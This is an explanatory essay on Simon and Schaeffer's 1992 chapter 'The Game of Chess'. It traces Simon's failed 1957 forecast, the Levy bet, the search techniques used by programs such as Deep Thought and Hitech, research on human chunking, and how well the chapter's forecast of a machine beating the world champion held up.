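# Simon and Schaeffer's "The Game of Chess" (1992) and its forecast of a computer beating the world champion

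## What did Simon and Newell predict in 1957, and what had happened by the deadline?

Herbert Simon and Jonathan Schaeffer wrote "The Game of Chess" as the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory with Economic Applications*, whose first volume came out in 1992. Simon shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Allen Newell in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he had studied how limited information and limited powers of calculation constrain human decision-makers before he worked with computers. Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, wrote Phoenix, a program that tied for first place at the 1986 world computer championship. In the chapter they review how people and machines play chess, and they forecast that machines would overtake the best human within a few years. The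 forecast is interesting partly because Simon had made an earlier one that was badly wrong. In 1957 he told an audience that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The second forecast could be checked in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

### Trees, evaluations and ratings

A chess game tree shows every possible continuation from a position. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, where the opponent has a choice of moves, and so on to the end of the game. A ply is one move by one side, so a full move is two ply. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the number of legal moves in a typical position between 30 and 40. If it is 30, there are 900 lines of play after two ply, 810,000 after four and 729 million after six. The usual figure for complete games is 10^120, an estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon. The programmers' magazine Dr.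 Dobb's points out that this is more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

No machine can search the game tree to its ends, so a program stops somewhere and uses an evaluation function to score each position it has reached. The score is mostly a count of material. In hundredths of a pawn, Regan values a knight or bishop at 300 to 350, a rook at around 500 and a queen at 850 to 1,000. Programmers then adjust the total for factors such as mobility and king safety.

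Minimax uses these numbers to choose a move. It works back from the end of the search, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that leaves White two pawns ahead and another that leaves White a pawn behind. After the second, Black's replies leave White either level or half a pawn ahead. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth minus one and the second is worth zero. White therefore plays the second, even though the first could have led to a two-pawn advantage.

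A group at Los Alamos programmed a computer to play this way in 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1988), in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, a reprint of their 1958 paper, called the result an almost perfect example of the type of system Shannon had specified. The program followed every continuation for two moves by each side, scored the final positions on material and mobility, and chose its move by minimax. It played on a reduced six-by-six board and beat a beginner.

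The Elo rating is a number for a player's strength, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. A player whose rating is *x* points above the opponent's can expect to take this share of the points, where a win counts one and a draw a half:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

The share is one half when *x* is zero and about 76%, or 7.6 points from ten games, when *x* is 200. Regan gives 2200 as the informal mark of a master, 2400 as the requirement for international master and 2500 for grandmaster. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800. National federations keep their own ratings, which drift away from the international ones, so comparisons between the two are rough.

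### The speech of 14 November 1957

In November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at the Pittsburgh meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to the running of organisations. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* in the journal *Operations Research*. Although Simon spoke alone, the content was joint work, and they cited Genesis as their precedent: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau."

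Their argument started by separating well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve with known, feasible techniques, from all others, which are ill-structured. In the extracts reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon gives two examples of ill-structured problems. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words rather than numbers, and the question of how good an educational system is has a vague goal. He added a third group, the many practical problems for which no workable algorithm exists. He told the operations researchers that their field had so far had more to do with the factory manager than with the vice-president.

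Chess is an unusual ill-structured problem because its rules are exact and nobody disputes what counts as winning. It is ill-structured only because the game tree is too big for any feasible procedure to search completely, so it is much easier for a computer to handle than the sick-leave policy.

Simon told the banquet that computers could now tackle ill-structured problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. He and Newell had conceived the first heuristic problem-solving program, the Logic Theorist, in December 1955, according to *Allen Newell*, a memoir from the National Academies Press. By 1957 it had proved 38 of the 52 logic theorems that its makers gave it from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Simon also described a program, written by two researchers, that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. One computer designed small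 electric motors to customers' specifications, another composed music, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several, he said, "know the rudiments of chess".

Simon said he could not give the detailed evidence in his 1957 talk, and he warned that examples of success were "still very few". Based on those examples and the pace of research, he made four predictions, which Dreyfus (1965) quotes in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The first was that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, provided the rules allowed it to compete. The others were that, within the same ten years, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about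 the characteristics of programs.

The proviso covers a ban by the chess authorities, but not the possibility that programs would still be too weak for a ban to matter. Programs had a very long way to go from the rudiments of the game to the world title, and Simon gave his audience no measured rate of improvement from which to estimate whether that would take ten years or forty. He had a handful of recent first successes in unrelated fields. These were decent evidence that the method worked at all, but gave little indication of how far it would get by a given date.

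Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell also worked, objected in a letter to the journal. Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, began by mockingly advising those who wished to be prophets with honour in their own time and country to follow the "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." (The name is presumably a joke on his own "principle of optimality", the central rule of a method of calculation he had invented.) He had a point, because anyone who predicts that machines will someday do something can always ask for more time, while a single demonstration can prove a sceptic wrong. But the criticism applies less to Simon, who had set a deadline of ten years, short enough for people to remember. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, replied in the same issue. They summarised Bellman's complaint as three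 charges, that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and set out to answer each in turn.

### The program of 1958

By then Newell and Simon had written a chess program with Cliff Shaw of RAND. It ran on a machine called Johnniac and, according to Dr. Dobb's, took more than an hour per move.

They designed it differently from the Los Alamos program, closer to the way they thought people play. It started from goals, such as keeping the balance of material, controlling the centre of the board and bringing the pieces into play, rather than from a list of all legal moves. Each goal had its own move generator, a routine that proposed only moves that served that goal. The one for the centre, for example, might propose pushing a central pawn. The program checked how each proposed move affected the other goals, and played the first one that met a set standard, without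 looking for a better one. Simon called this way of deciding "satisficing", and he held that managers do much the same.

The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that the heuristics were meant to reduce the number of moves to explore. If the goals generate three moves at each turn instead of thirty, a four-ply search covers 81 lines instead of 810,000. However, the program will never find a strong move that none of its goals generates.

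In practice, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program played weakly, and its few working goals suited only the opening. They wrote in 1958 that it was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could not say much about its behaviour, though they thought it "good in the opening". Dreyfus, a philosopher and fierce critic of the whole field, collected these remarks and reported that a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves in October 1960. He also accused the three men of keeping quiet about such games while other people repeated their claims. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which included a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties and whether he had implied that the chess prediction was almost fulfilled. There was less to dispute about the quality of the program's chess, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves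 put it level with the Los Alamos program and one from IBM, and described the play of all three as "mediocre".

### The deadline, and David Levy's bet

In December 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, "and the world championship tournament is only two years away." He was right about the championship, but a program was soon beating amateurs. In 1966 Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT, wrote Mac Hack VI, which evaluated about ten positions a second. At the 1967 Massachusetts championship it beat a player rated 1510, the first time a computer had won a game in a human tournament. That year Papert and others at MIT challenged Dreyfus to play it, and it checkmated him in the middle of the board. Simon enjoyed the game and called it a cliffhanger between two woodpushers, or poor players.

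In November 1967, Tigran Petrosian was still world champion. At the end of 1968, Mac Hack VI had a rating of 1529 on the American scale, where the average was near 1500. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1529 would score fewer than four points in a thousand games against a player rated 2500, the bottom of the grandmaster range. This estimate is rough because the gap is so wide and the ratings come from two federations' scales, but the order of magnitude is safe. In ten years, computers had gone from the rudiments of chess to the level of an ordinary club player. This was real progress but nowhere near what Simon had predicted, and the proviso about the rules never came into play.

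The miss did not stop other people in the field from giving chess another ten years. In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, went to a conference on artificial intelligence in Edinburgh, and at a cocktail party one evening he won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a professor at Stanford and one of the field's leading figures. McCarthy remarked that within ten years there would be a program that could beat Levy. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, tell what followed in Levy's own words. He offered to bet McCarthy £500, then worth $1,250, that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, who was sitting on the floor nearby, took half of the bet. (Regan names Newell as the man on the other side. Levy was there, and his account is the one to follow.)

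McCarthy had set a far lower bar than Simon. Levy became an international master, and his rating of 2380 in the early 1970s was strong but well below a world champion's. McCarthy also had ten more years of programs to judge from. He and Michie still lost the bet. In September 1978, when the ten years were up, Levy played a match against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, written by a group at Northwestern University, and won by 3½ to 1½. His lead over the programs was smaller than it had been a few years earlier, because his rating had slipped to 2320 and the previous version of the program had reached 2040. With those ratings, the formula gives him about 4.2 points from five games, so he did slightly worse than expected, though five games are too few to conclude much.

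Levy kept playing computers after winning his bet. In April 1984, in London, he won all four games against Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion. In December 1989, also in London, he lost 0–4 to Carnegie Mellon University's Deep Thought, which ran in Pittsburgh and sent its moves by telephone line to a man at the board. The loss came eleven years after the bet had ended and twenty-two years after the deadline for the 1957 prediction. The manuscript of Simon and Schaeffer's chapter is dated 14 December 1989.

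## What does the chapter say about how people and machines play chess?

Simon and Schaeffer (1992) begin *The game of chess*, their chapter in a handbook of game theory, by saying that classical game theory makes chess trivial. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so minimax can work back from the endings and assign one of these results to every position, including the first. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had already imagined two players of unlimited intellect who draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, after which one either resigns or offers a draw that the other accepts.

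The theory guarantees that the labels exist but gives no practical way to find them. Shannon reached his figure of 10^120 by assuming that a game lasts forty full moves and that each one multiplies the lines of play by roughly 1,000. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need about 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but much too modest.)

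In the manuscript, Simon and Schaeffer give the number of possible games as 10^44. This looks like a slip, because the figure is close to the usual estimates for the number of possible positions, which Shannon put at roughly 10^43. Games far outnumber positions, since players can reach the same position through many different move orders. The slip does not affect the argument. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) reported in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that Deep Thought, which they had built, examined 750,000 positions a second. At that speed, even 10^44 positions would take about 4 × 10^30 years.

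In the printed abstract, Simon and Schaeffer conclude that any theory of chess with real content has to deal with "procedural rationality in choosing moves". Procedural rationality means choosing well with the knowledge and computing power one has, whereas substantive rationality means finding the objectively best action. Simon had earlier illustrated the difference with the problem of the optimal diet, where one person might care about the diet itself and another about the method of working it out. Chess players usually can't work out the best move, so a theory of chess has to study how they choose.

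A good method therefore depends on the player. With limited computing power, a player can examine a few variations thoroughly or a great many briefly. People do the first, and by 1989 the strongest programs did the second.

### How people choose a move

The evidence on human search comes mainly from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who studied strong players' thinking in the 1940s. The manuscript cites his finding that a player searches only about 100 branches before choosing a move. Deep Thought could examine 135 million positions in three minutes, roughly the time for a tournament move. Branches and positions are not quite the same unit, but the computer searched far more than human players, who were still competitive with it.

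In Simon's account, strong players recognise a great deal before they start to search. A chunk is a familiar pattern of pieces that a strong player takes in as one unit, such as a castled king behind its three pawns. Recognising a chunk reminds the player what it means and which moves usually suit it. According to the manuscript, a master knows about 50,000 chunks and needs ten years of training. Simon and his colleague William Chase had equated those ten years with 10,000 hours of practice, which works out at five new chunks an hour.

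The best-known evidence for chunks is a memory experiment. A player sees a position of about 25 pieces for a few seconds and then tries to rebuild it. According to the manuscript, when the position comes from a real game, a master replaces about 23 pieces and a weaker player about six. If the experimenter scatters the pieces at random, both replace about six. So the master's advantage depends on the board containing familiar patterns, not simply on having a better memory.

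The result for random boards was too simple, because stronger players usually recall more of the pieces. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about 17 times in 10,000. The exception was Chase and Simon's 1973 experiment, which had only three subjects. The averages were also mostly below the manuscript's figure of six. In the other 12 experiments, the weakest groups averaged 2 to 3.4 pieces and the strongest 2.5 to 8.4.

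Gobet and Simon put this small advantage at about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with five for positions from real games. They also checked whether masters were just guessing more often and found no sign of it in the number of pieces players put on wrong squares.

This correction supports the chunk theory. A random board will contain a few familiar patterns by accident, and a player who knows more patterns should spot more of them. The result is harder to explain with theories that attribute expertise to a grasp of the whole position, because a random position has no overall meaning. The effect also appears outside chess. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) gathered 55 experiments from fields including music, programming and sport, and experts recalled scrambled material better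 in 49 of them. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

The figure of 50,000 chunks is less well supported. Simon and his co-workers proposed it in 1973 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, about the size of an educated person's vocabulary. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that one chunk might cover the same pattern for both White and Black, which would halve the number, and might also cover that pattern elsewhere on the board, which would reduce it further.

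In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) tested Holding's idea by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. If players store patterns without their locations, swapping left and right should not affect recall. But masters' recall fell from 77% of the pieces to 63%, and weaker players' recall fell by less. Swapping the two colours made no reliable difference. Gobet and Simon concluded that the estimate of 50,000 was not excessive, but their results fit Holding's point about colour better than his point about location. Accepting the point about colour would reduce the estimate to 25,000, which is still the same order of magnitude.

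### How alpha-beta search saves work

A program that relies on search has to examine positions quickly and skip those that cannot affect its choice of move. Alpha-beta search gives the same result as minimax, but it stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available.

In the tree below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The scores are in pawns from White's point of view. The tree's shape and the values of White's three moves (+1, −7 and −6) match those in Shannon's paper, but the individual replies are made up.

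| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | What White learns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +3 | worth +1 |
| B | −7 | skipped | skipped | worth −7 at most |
| C | +2 | −6 | skipped | worth −6 at most |

The program scores all three replies to A and finds that Black can hold White to +1. White loses seven pawns after Black's first reply to B. Black can always choose that reply, so the program skips the others. The first reply to C doesn't rule it out, but the second does. The program therefore finds that A is best after scoring six positions instead of nine.

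The number of positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it had tried Black's strong reply to C first, it would have scored only five positions. If it had taken White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine, since each move would have looked better than the one before (assuming the skipped replies are no better for Black than the ones in the table).

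Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the general formula, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved. If every position has *W* moves and the search goes *D* ply deep, the smallest number of final positions that the program must score is

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round half of *D* up in the first term and down in the second. With three moves and two ply, the formula gives five positions, as in the example. With 35 moves and eight ply, it gives about 3 million, which is about twice the square root of the 2.25 trillion that plain minimax would score.

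The square root appears because the program must try all of White's other moves to show that they are no better, but it needs only one good reply by Black to reject each. The tree therefore branches fully only at every second ply, so a program with well-ordered moves can search almost twice as deep for the same effort. Hsu and colleagues estimated that each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by about 38 without alpha-beta and by six with it.

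Marsland writes that Simon, Newell and Shaw described this kind of pruning in 1958, though Knuth and Moore traced the idea to McCarthy's group at MIT. Schaeffer later developed the history heuristic for ordering moves. It counts how often each move has proved best or refuted a line anywhere in the tree, and the program tries the most successful moves first.

### Three periods of chess programming

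Simon and Schaeffer divide the work on chess programs into three periods, with breaks at 1975 and 1985. The early programs relied heavily on selective search, as Newell, Shaw and Simon's had in 1958. Greenblatt's Mac Hack VI, for example, considered only the few most promising moves in each position, and fewer as it looked deeper. Like the 1958 program, these early programs could miss the key move because they never searched it.

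Alpha-beta doesn't carry this risk, since it skips only what cannot change the answer. Brute-force search took over between 1975 and 1985. Marsland says in *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) that Cray Blitz's programmers stopped discarding moves once they had a faster computer. At the 1980 world computer championship, the brute-force machine Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then beat it convincingly in a play-off. Marsland thought this was perhaps the best evidence so far that searching deeper could more than make up for missing chess knowledge.

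Brute-force programs typically suffered from the horizon effect. Suppose a program is about to lose its queen, but can push a pawn in the attacker's way. The opponent takes the pawn, the program pushes another, and each exchange uses up two ply. After four pawns, an eight-ply search reaches its limit with the queen still on the board. The program counts only the loss of four pawns, although it will lose the queen as well. Programmers reduced the problem by following captures until the position settled down, but Marsland still called it unresolved in 1991.

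After 1985 programmers put more effort into deciding which lines to search more deeply. Simon and Schaeffer's example is singular extensions, a method that Hsu proposed for ChipTest, the forerunner of Deep Thought. He had noticed two programs playing into a line of forced moves whose outcome neither could calculate, so luck decided which one came out ahead.

A singular move is one that is much better than all the alternatives. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, a program finds one by searching the alternatives to a reduced depth to check whether any comes within a set margin of the leading move. If none does, it searches the leading move again, more deeply than usual. The method suits cases such as a trapped bishop, where the defender's good replies dwindle to one before the bishop is captured. In one game it let the machine announce mate within 19 moves. A program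 with singular extensions searches some lines more deeply without discarding others, unlike the selective programs before 1975.

ChipTest won every game at the 1987 North American computer championship, and Hsu and colleagues wrote that this ended the reign of pure brute force. It is hard to tell how much singular extensions contributed, because ChipTest also examined at least 400,000 positions a second, four times as many as Cray Blitz. Someone in a newsgroup later asked about a report by Anantharaman that singular extensions gave no net benefit, because detecting the singular moves used up the gain. Hyatt (1998), one of Cray Blitz's programmers, pointed out that this result was based only on tactical test positions.

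### Deep Thought and Hitech

Simon and Schaeffer compare two machines from Carnegie Mellon, Simon's own university. Deep Thought is their example of speed and Hitech their example of knowledge. Graduate students built Deep Thought, which had 250 chips on one circuit board. A group led by Hans Berliner built Hitech, which had 64 chips for generating moves, one for each square. Hitech searched 120,000 positions a second, about a sixth of Deep Thought's rate. Since each ply takes about six times as much computation as the last, Deep Thought could search roughly one ply deeper.

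Berliner concentrated on pattern recognisers, which pick out features of a position that matter to its evaluation. In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), he reported that Hitech's rating had risen from 2233 in October 1985 to an estimated 2405 in July 1988. He credited the recent improvement to better knowledge and search, with no increase in speed. He admitted that much of the earlier rise had come from opponents who played carelessly and threw away won games.

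Hitech and Deep Thought differed in degree. Hitech was slightly faster than Cray Blitz, one of the leading brute-force programs, and by 1988 it had singular extensions too. Deep Thought had an evaluation function with about 120 adjustable parameters. Its builders tuned the weights automatically on 900 master games so that the machine's choice of moves matched the masters' as closely as possible. Hsu and colleagues thought the result was about as good as Hitech's evaluation but not as good as those of the best commercial machines.

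Their results in 1989 didn't settle the matter either. Deep Thought won the world computer championship convincingly, but about six months later the two machines tied for first at the North American championship.

### Learning, planning and the human model

Simon and Schaeffer saw two weaknesses in all the programs of their time: they did not learn, and they had no long-term plans. Deep Thought's builders agreed about the first, writing that the machine "remembers everything but learns nothing". This is a serious handicap in tournaments, because opponents do learn, and the same trap can work twice against a program that doesn't. Berliner estimated that four in five of the people willing to play Hitech came well prepared, and some had collected all of its games that they could find.

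Marsland mentions two exceptions, projects that had improved chess programs through learning. Deep Thought's tuning was also learning of a sort, though from other players' games. But learning had received little attention. According to the programme for the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), held at a leading conference on artificial intelligence, Schaeffer would discuss areas of research neglected because the field had treated chess as competitive engineering rather than science. Another speaker was to present Morph, a program that learned patterns for itself.

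Programs lack plans because of how search works. A program looks a certain distance ahead, plays a move, and starts the calculation again on its next turn. It can favour an idea that takes fifteen moves to work only if its evaluation function happens to reward the early steps. Berliner saw the problem when Hitech played Ed Formanek, an international master, for the Pennsylvania championship in July 1988. For several moves both sides shuffled their pieces without clear aims, and Berliner began to worry that Hitech would spoil its position, but then Formanek made a mistake.

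The end of the same game is good evidence for another of the chapter's suggestions, that machine play might turn out to be better than the human model. Hitech put a pawn on the same colour square as its own bishop, which players learn to avoid because the pawn gets in the bishop's way. Berliner called the move strange-looking, and it began the manoeuvre that won the game. Three moves later Hitech surprised him again with a pawn advance it had found in 16 seconds.

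This was quite a concession from Simon, whose 1958 program had followed human methods, but it fits his theory. A person who can examine 100 branches has to select them very carefully, and knowing 50,000 chunks is a good way to do that. A machine that can examine 100 million positions has less need of chunks and may do better with a procedure that no person could use. The same theory would then describe both players even if they think differently.

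Simon and Schaeffer close by claiming that a theory of bounded rationality, or how to decide well within such limits, is emerging. Chess partly supports this claim. Research on the game had produced several procedures that demonstrably worked and a fairly detailed account of human skill, but no general rule for predicting which procedure would suit a given player or problem. Economists later took up part of the task. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998) analyses players who try each available action once and then choose the one with the best result, and it defines an equilibrium for games between them. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter's *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior* (2020) compares professionals' chess moves with a rational benchmark taken from chess engines, which also cannot search the whole game tree.

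## What did the revised forecast say, and how did it compare with others of its time?

In the manuscript, Simon and Schaeffer write that the date when machines will overtake the best human player is "difficult to predict". They add that the question is not "if" but "when", and that it is "a matter of a few years".

The revised forecast is much vaguer than the 1957 prediction. It contains no year or probability, and "a few years" could mean three or, at a stretch, ten. It also does not define overtaking the champion, which could mean winning a single game, winning a long match, or earning a higher rating without ever playing the champion.

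The manuscript is dated 14 December 1989, but Simon and Schaeffer published the chapter in 1992. Someone reading the handbook that year would naturally count from 1992 and put the forecast's deadline more than two years too late. The forecast is also a joint statement, so it is weak evidence of what either man thought by himself, and Schaeffer soon wrote something rather different under his own name.

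### Grandmasters start to lose

Simon and Schaeffer made the forecast because machines had begun to beat grandmasters, hardware was getting faster, and deeper search seemed able to make up for missing chess knowledge.

The victories over grandmasters began in September 1988, when Hitech beat Arnold Denker, a former US champion, by 3½ to ½. Denker held the grandmaster title, but his rating was only 2410, about the same as Hitech's. Deep Thought's win over Bent Larsen that November, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, was more impressive. Larsen had once contended for the world title and still ranked 96th in the world, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). Deep Thought also won five other games at the tournament and tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles.

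The machine kept up this level afterwards. Hsu and colleagues reported that by the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten games against grandmasters under tournament conditions, and 86% in 14 games against international masters. They placed it in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. So there was good evidence that a machine could compete with grandmasters, but little to show how it would do against the best player in the world.

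### Kasparov against Deep Thought, October 1989

On 22 October 1989, less than eight weeks before the date on the manuscript, Kasparov played Deep Thought twice in New York and won both games.

The score was unsurprising given the players' ratings, which Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) listed as 2551 for Deep Thought and 2795 for Kasparov. With a gap of 244 points, the Elo formula gives the machine an expected score of about 20%, or 0.4 points from two games.

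Kasparov prepared by studying 50 of the machine's best games. Keene wrote in *Deep end*, his chess column on the match, that this preparation had shown Kasparov that the machine coped badly with slow strategic pressure and floundered in openings outside its usual repertoire. Kasparov beat it by exploiting one of these weaknesses in each game.

In the first game he played Black and gradually took away White's active moves. After 18 moves Deep Thought evaluated its position as better, although Keene thought Black already had a tangible edge. Nine moves later it evaluated the position as equal, but Keene considered it strategically lost for White. Deep Thought then moved its king into the corner and straight back out because it had no useful moves. It resigned after 52 moves.

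The second game was quicker. Deep Thought played a dubious opening line and went after material on its ninth move, which Keene called "insane". Kasparov took its queen on move 18, and it resigned after move 37.

The first game in particular counts against the idea that search can replace knowledge. Deep Thought lost because it misevaluated the position for a long time, not because of a short tactical oversight, and a slightly deeper search would probably have ended in more positions that it misevaluated in the same way. Hsu and colleagues say they used an experimental version with more hardware than usual, whose six processors could search more than two million positions a second. They found its play "rather disappointing".

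Kasparov predicted afterwards that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years, according to the Harvard Crimson. Keene thought even expecting the machine to reach grandmaster level was optimistic unless its strategic play improved enormously, which was a harsh judgment given that it had already beaten Larsen, a grandmaster.

### How many ply to the world title?

The manuscript includes arithmetic that shows why earlier hopes had failed. In the 1970s, programs seemed to gain about 250 rating points for each extra ply of search. They needed about 900 more points to reach the world champion's level, so four more ply looked like enough (900 / 250 = 3.6). Each ply multiplies the computing by four to eight, so four ply require a machine 256 to 4,096 times as fast. Building one is a large engineering problem, but it requires no new ideas about chess.

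Unfortunately, the gain fell to about 100 points per ply once programs passed 2200. Take a program rated 1800 and a champion rated 2700. The first 400 points cost 1.6 ply at the old rate, and the other 500 cost five ply at the new one. The total is 6.6 ply. That doesn't sound much worse than four, but the cost multiplies with every ply:

| Gap to close | Extra ply | Speed-up at 4 times per ply | Speed-up at 8 times per ply |
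|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 points, at 250 per ply | 4 (rounded up) | 256 | 4,096 |
| 900 points, at 250 per ply up to 2200 and 100 above | 6.6 | about 9,400 | about 910,000 |
| 244 points, at 100 per ply | 2.44 | about 29 | about 160 |

The last row applies the lower rate to the gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov in October 1989. It probably understates that gap, because Deep Thought's rating came from the American federation. Hsu and colleagues' figures imply a record rating of about 2900 for Kasparov, presumably on the American scale, which would make the gap about 350 points. Closing it would take 3.5 more ply and a machine 128 to about 1,450 times as fast.

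By this arithmetic, "a few years" was a reasonable forecast only if somebody built a special-purpose machine. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, they would take more than seven years to become even 29 times faster.

### Would speed be enough?

Hsu had joined IBM with two colleagues and was designing a faster chess chip, along with a system to run 1,000 of the chips together. The system was meant to examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times Deep Thought's speed.

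Hsu and colleagues expected this machine to play at a level of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought's recent results. They assumed that the old relation between speed and strength would continue, with each extra ply adding about 200 points and requiring six times the computing. A thousandfold speed-up would then add 3.9 ply, or about 770 points. At the manuscript's lower rate of 100 points per ply, the machine would still reach nearly 3000. They thought speed alone would make it a serious challenger and that other improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They expected the machine to play its first game that year, so the forecast left almost no time for delays.

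Berliner and three co-authors came to the opposite conclusion in the same year. They played versions of a program against each other and concluded that deeper search, without more knowledge, would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Regan quotes their warning that projected gains "have time and again been found to overestimate the actual gain". Murray Campbell was an author of both papers.

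Berliner may have changed his mind recently. In February 1989, The Press's *‘Deep Thought’ in chess* reported that he expected a successor to Deep Thought to surpass Kasparov within three years. But the article also wrongly called him the head of the Deep Thought project, so it may have misreported his opinion too.

There was already some evidence of diminishing returns from deeper search. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, one of Belle's two designers, had tested the program against copies of itself that searched to different depths. According to Regan, Thompson first found a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, but a later experiment with his colleague Joe Condon showed smaller gains beyond seven ply. Such tests are an unreliable guide to results against people, because both copies have the same weaknesses and neither can exploit them as Kasparov did.

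Adding knowledge was not easy either. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) contains separate views written for a conference panel. In it, Hsu wrote that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and had sometimes made the machine worse. He wanted people to identify the features that mattered and statistical methods to set their weights. If Hsu was right, Berliner could be wrong to expect knowledge to come from experts, even if programs did need it.

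Kasparov had a different objection, that the best players would adapt. He had already been wrong once. At a press conference in January 1988, he was asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", but Larsen lost to a computer ten months later. Kasparov was just as firm about the world title. In a 1989 interview, translated in *Chess and Computers*, he called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!"

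By 1990 Kasparov had softened his position. He told Hsu and colleagues that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the former champion and his challenger that year.) He reasoned that the best players could prepare for a machine's weaknesses. He had just done so himself, so this was more than bravado. It is also a fair criticism of the rating arithmetic, because a machine can earn a high rating against opponents who haven't studied it and then do worse against one who has. But to prepare this way, a player needs enough of the machine's games to study, and the weaknesses must still be there when the match begins.

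### What other people expected

Expert opinion had varied widely a few years earlier. At a 1984 conference in San Francisco, a panel discussed when computers would become unbeatable at chess. Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist who organised computer tournaments, said it would take five years. Hyatt and another programmer said it would happen around the end of the century, and Thompson said only that it was inevitable. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

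In 1986 Levy plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend, which reached world championship level in 1994. A cruder extrapolation gives a similar date. Between Mac Hack VI's 1529 at the end of 1968 and Deep Thought's 2551 in October 1989, the best programs gained about 49 points a year. At that pace, a gap of 244 points would close in five years, in late 1994, and the larger gap of 350 points would close in late 1996. Extrapolation doesn't require a theory of why programs improve, but it assumes that improvement won't slow down near the top.

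Levy doesn't seem to have trusted the line. The newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993) includes a summary of a survey from Levy and Newborn's book *How Computers Play Chess*. At the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program could defeat the world champion. Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than the date from his graph. Hsu said 1994, Hyatt said 2000, and one respondent said never. The average was 2005, leaving out anyone who gave no date, and the median seems to have been about 2000.

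In the 1993 discussion, Hyatt became more pessimistic and moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. His reason was the difficulty of evaluating an isolated passed pawn. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns that can stop it from advancing, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawns beside it to protect it. A pawn that is both sometimes wins the game and sometimes ties down the pieces that have to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead to determine this. He thought Kasparov could survive the machines' tactics and beat them on judgments like this.

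Some other forecasts were closer to Simon and Schaeffer's. In Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted that a computer would be world champion within four years. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, thought it plausible that programs would be able to defeat the champion "within the next ten years". He had also given Levy a ten-year forecast in 1968, and lost money on it. This time he specified "normal match conditions" and explained that known techniques would be enough once the hardware improved, probably with special chess hardware. His forecast is better than the one in the manuscript because a reader can tell what would make it false.

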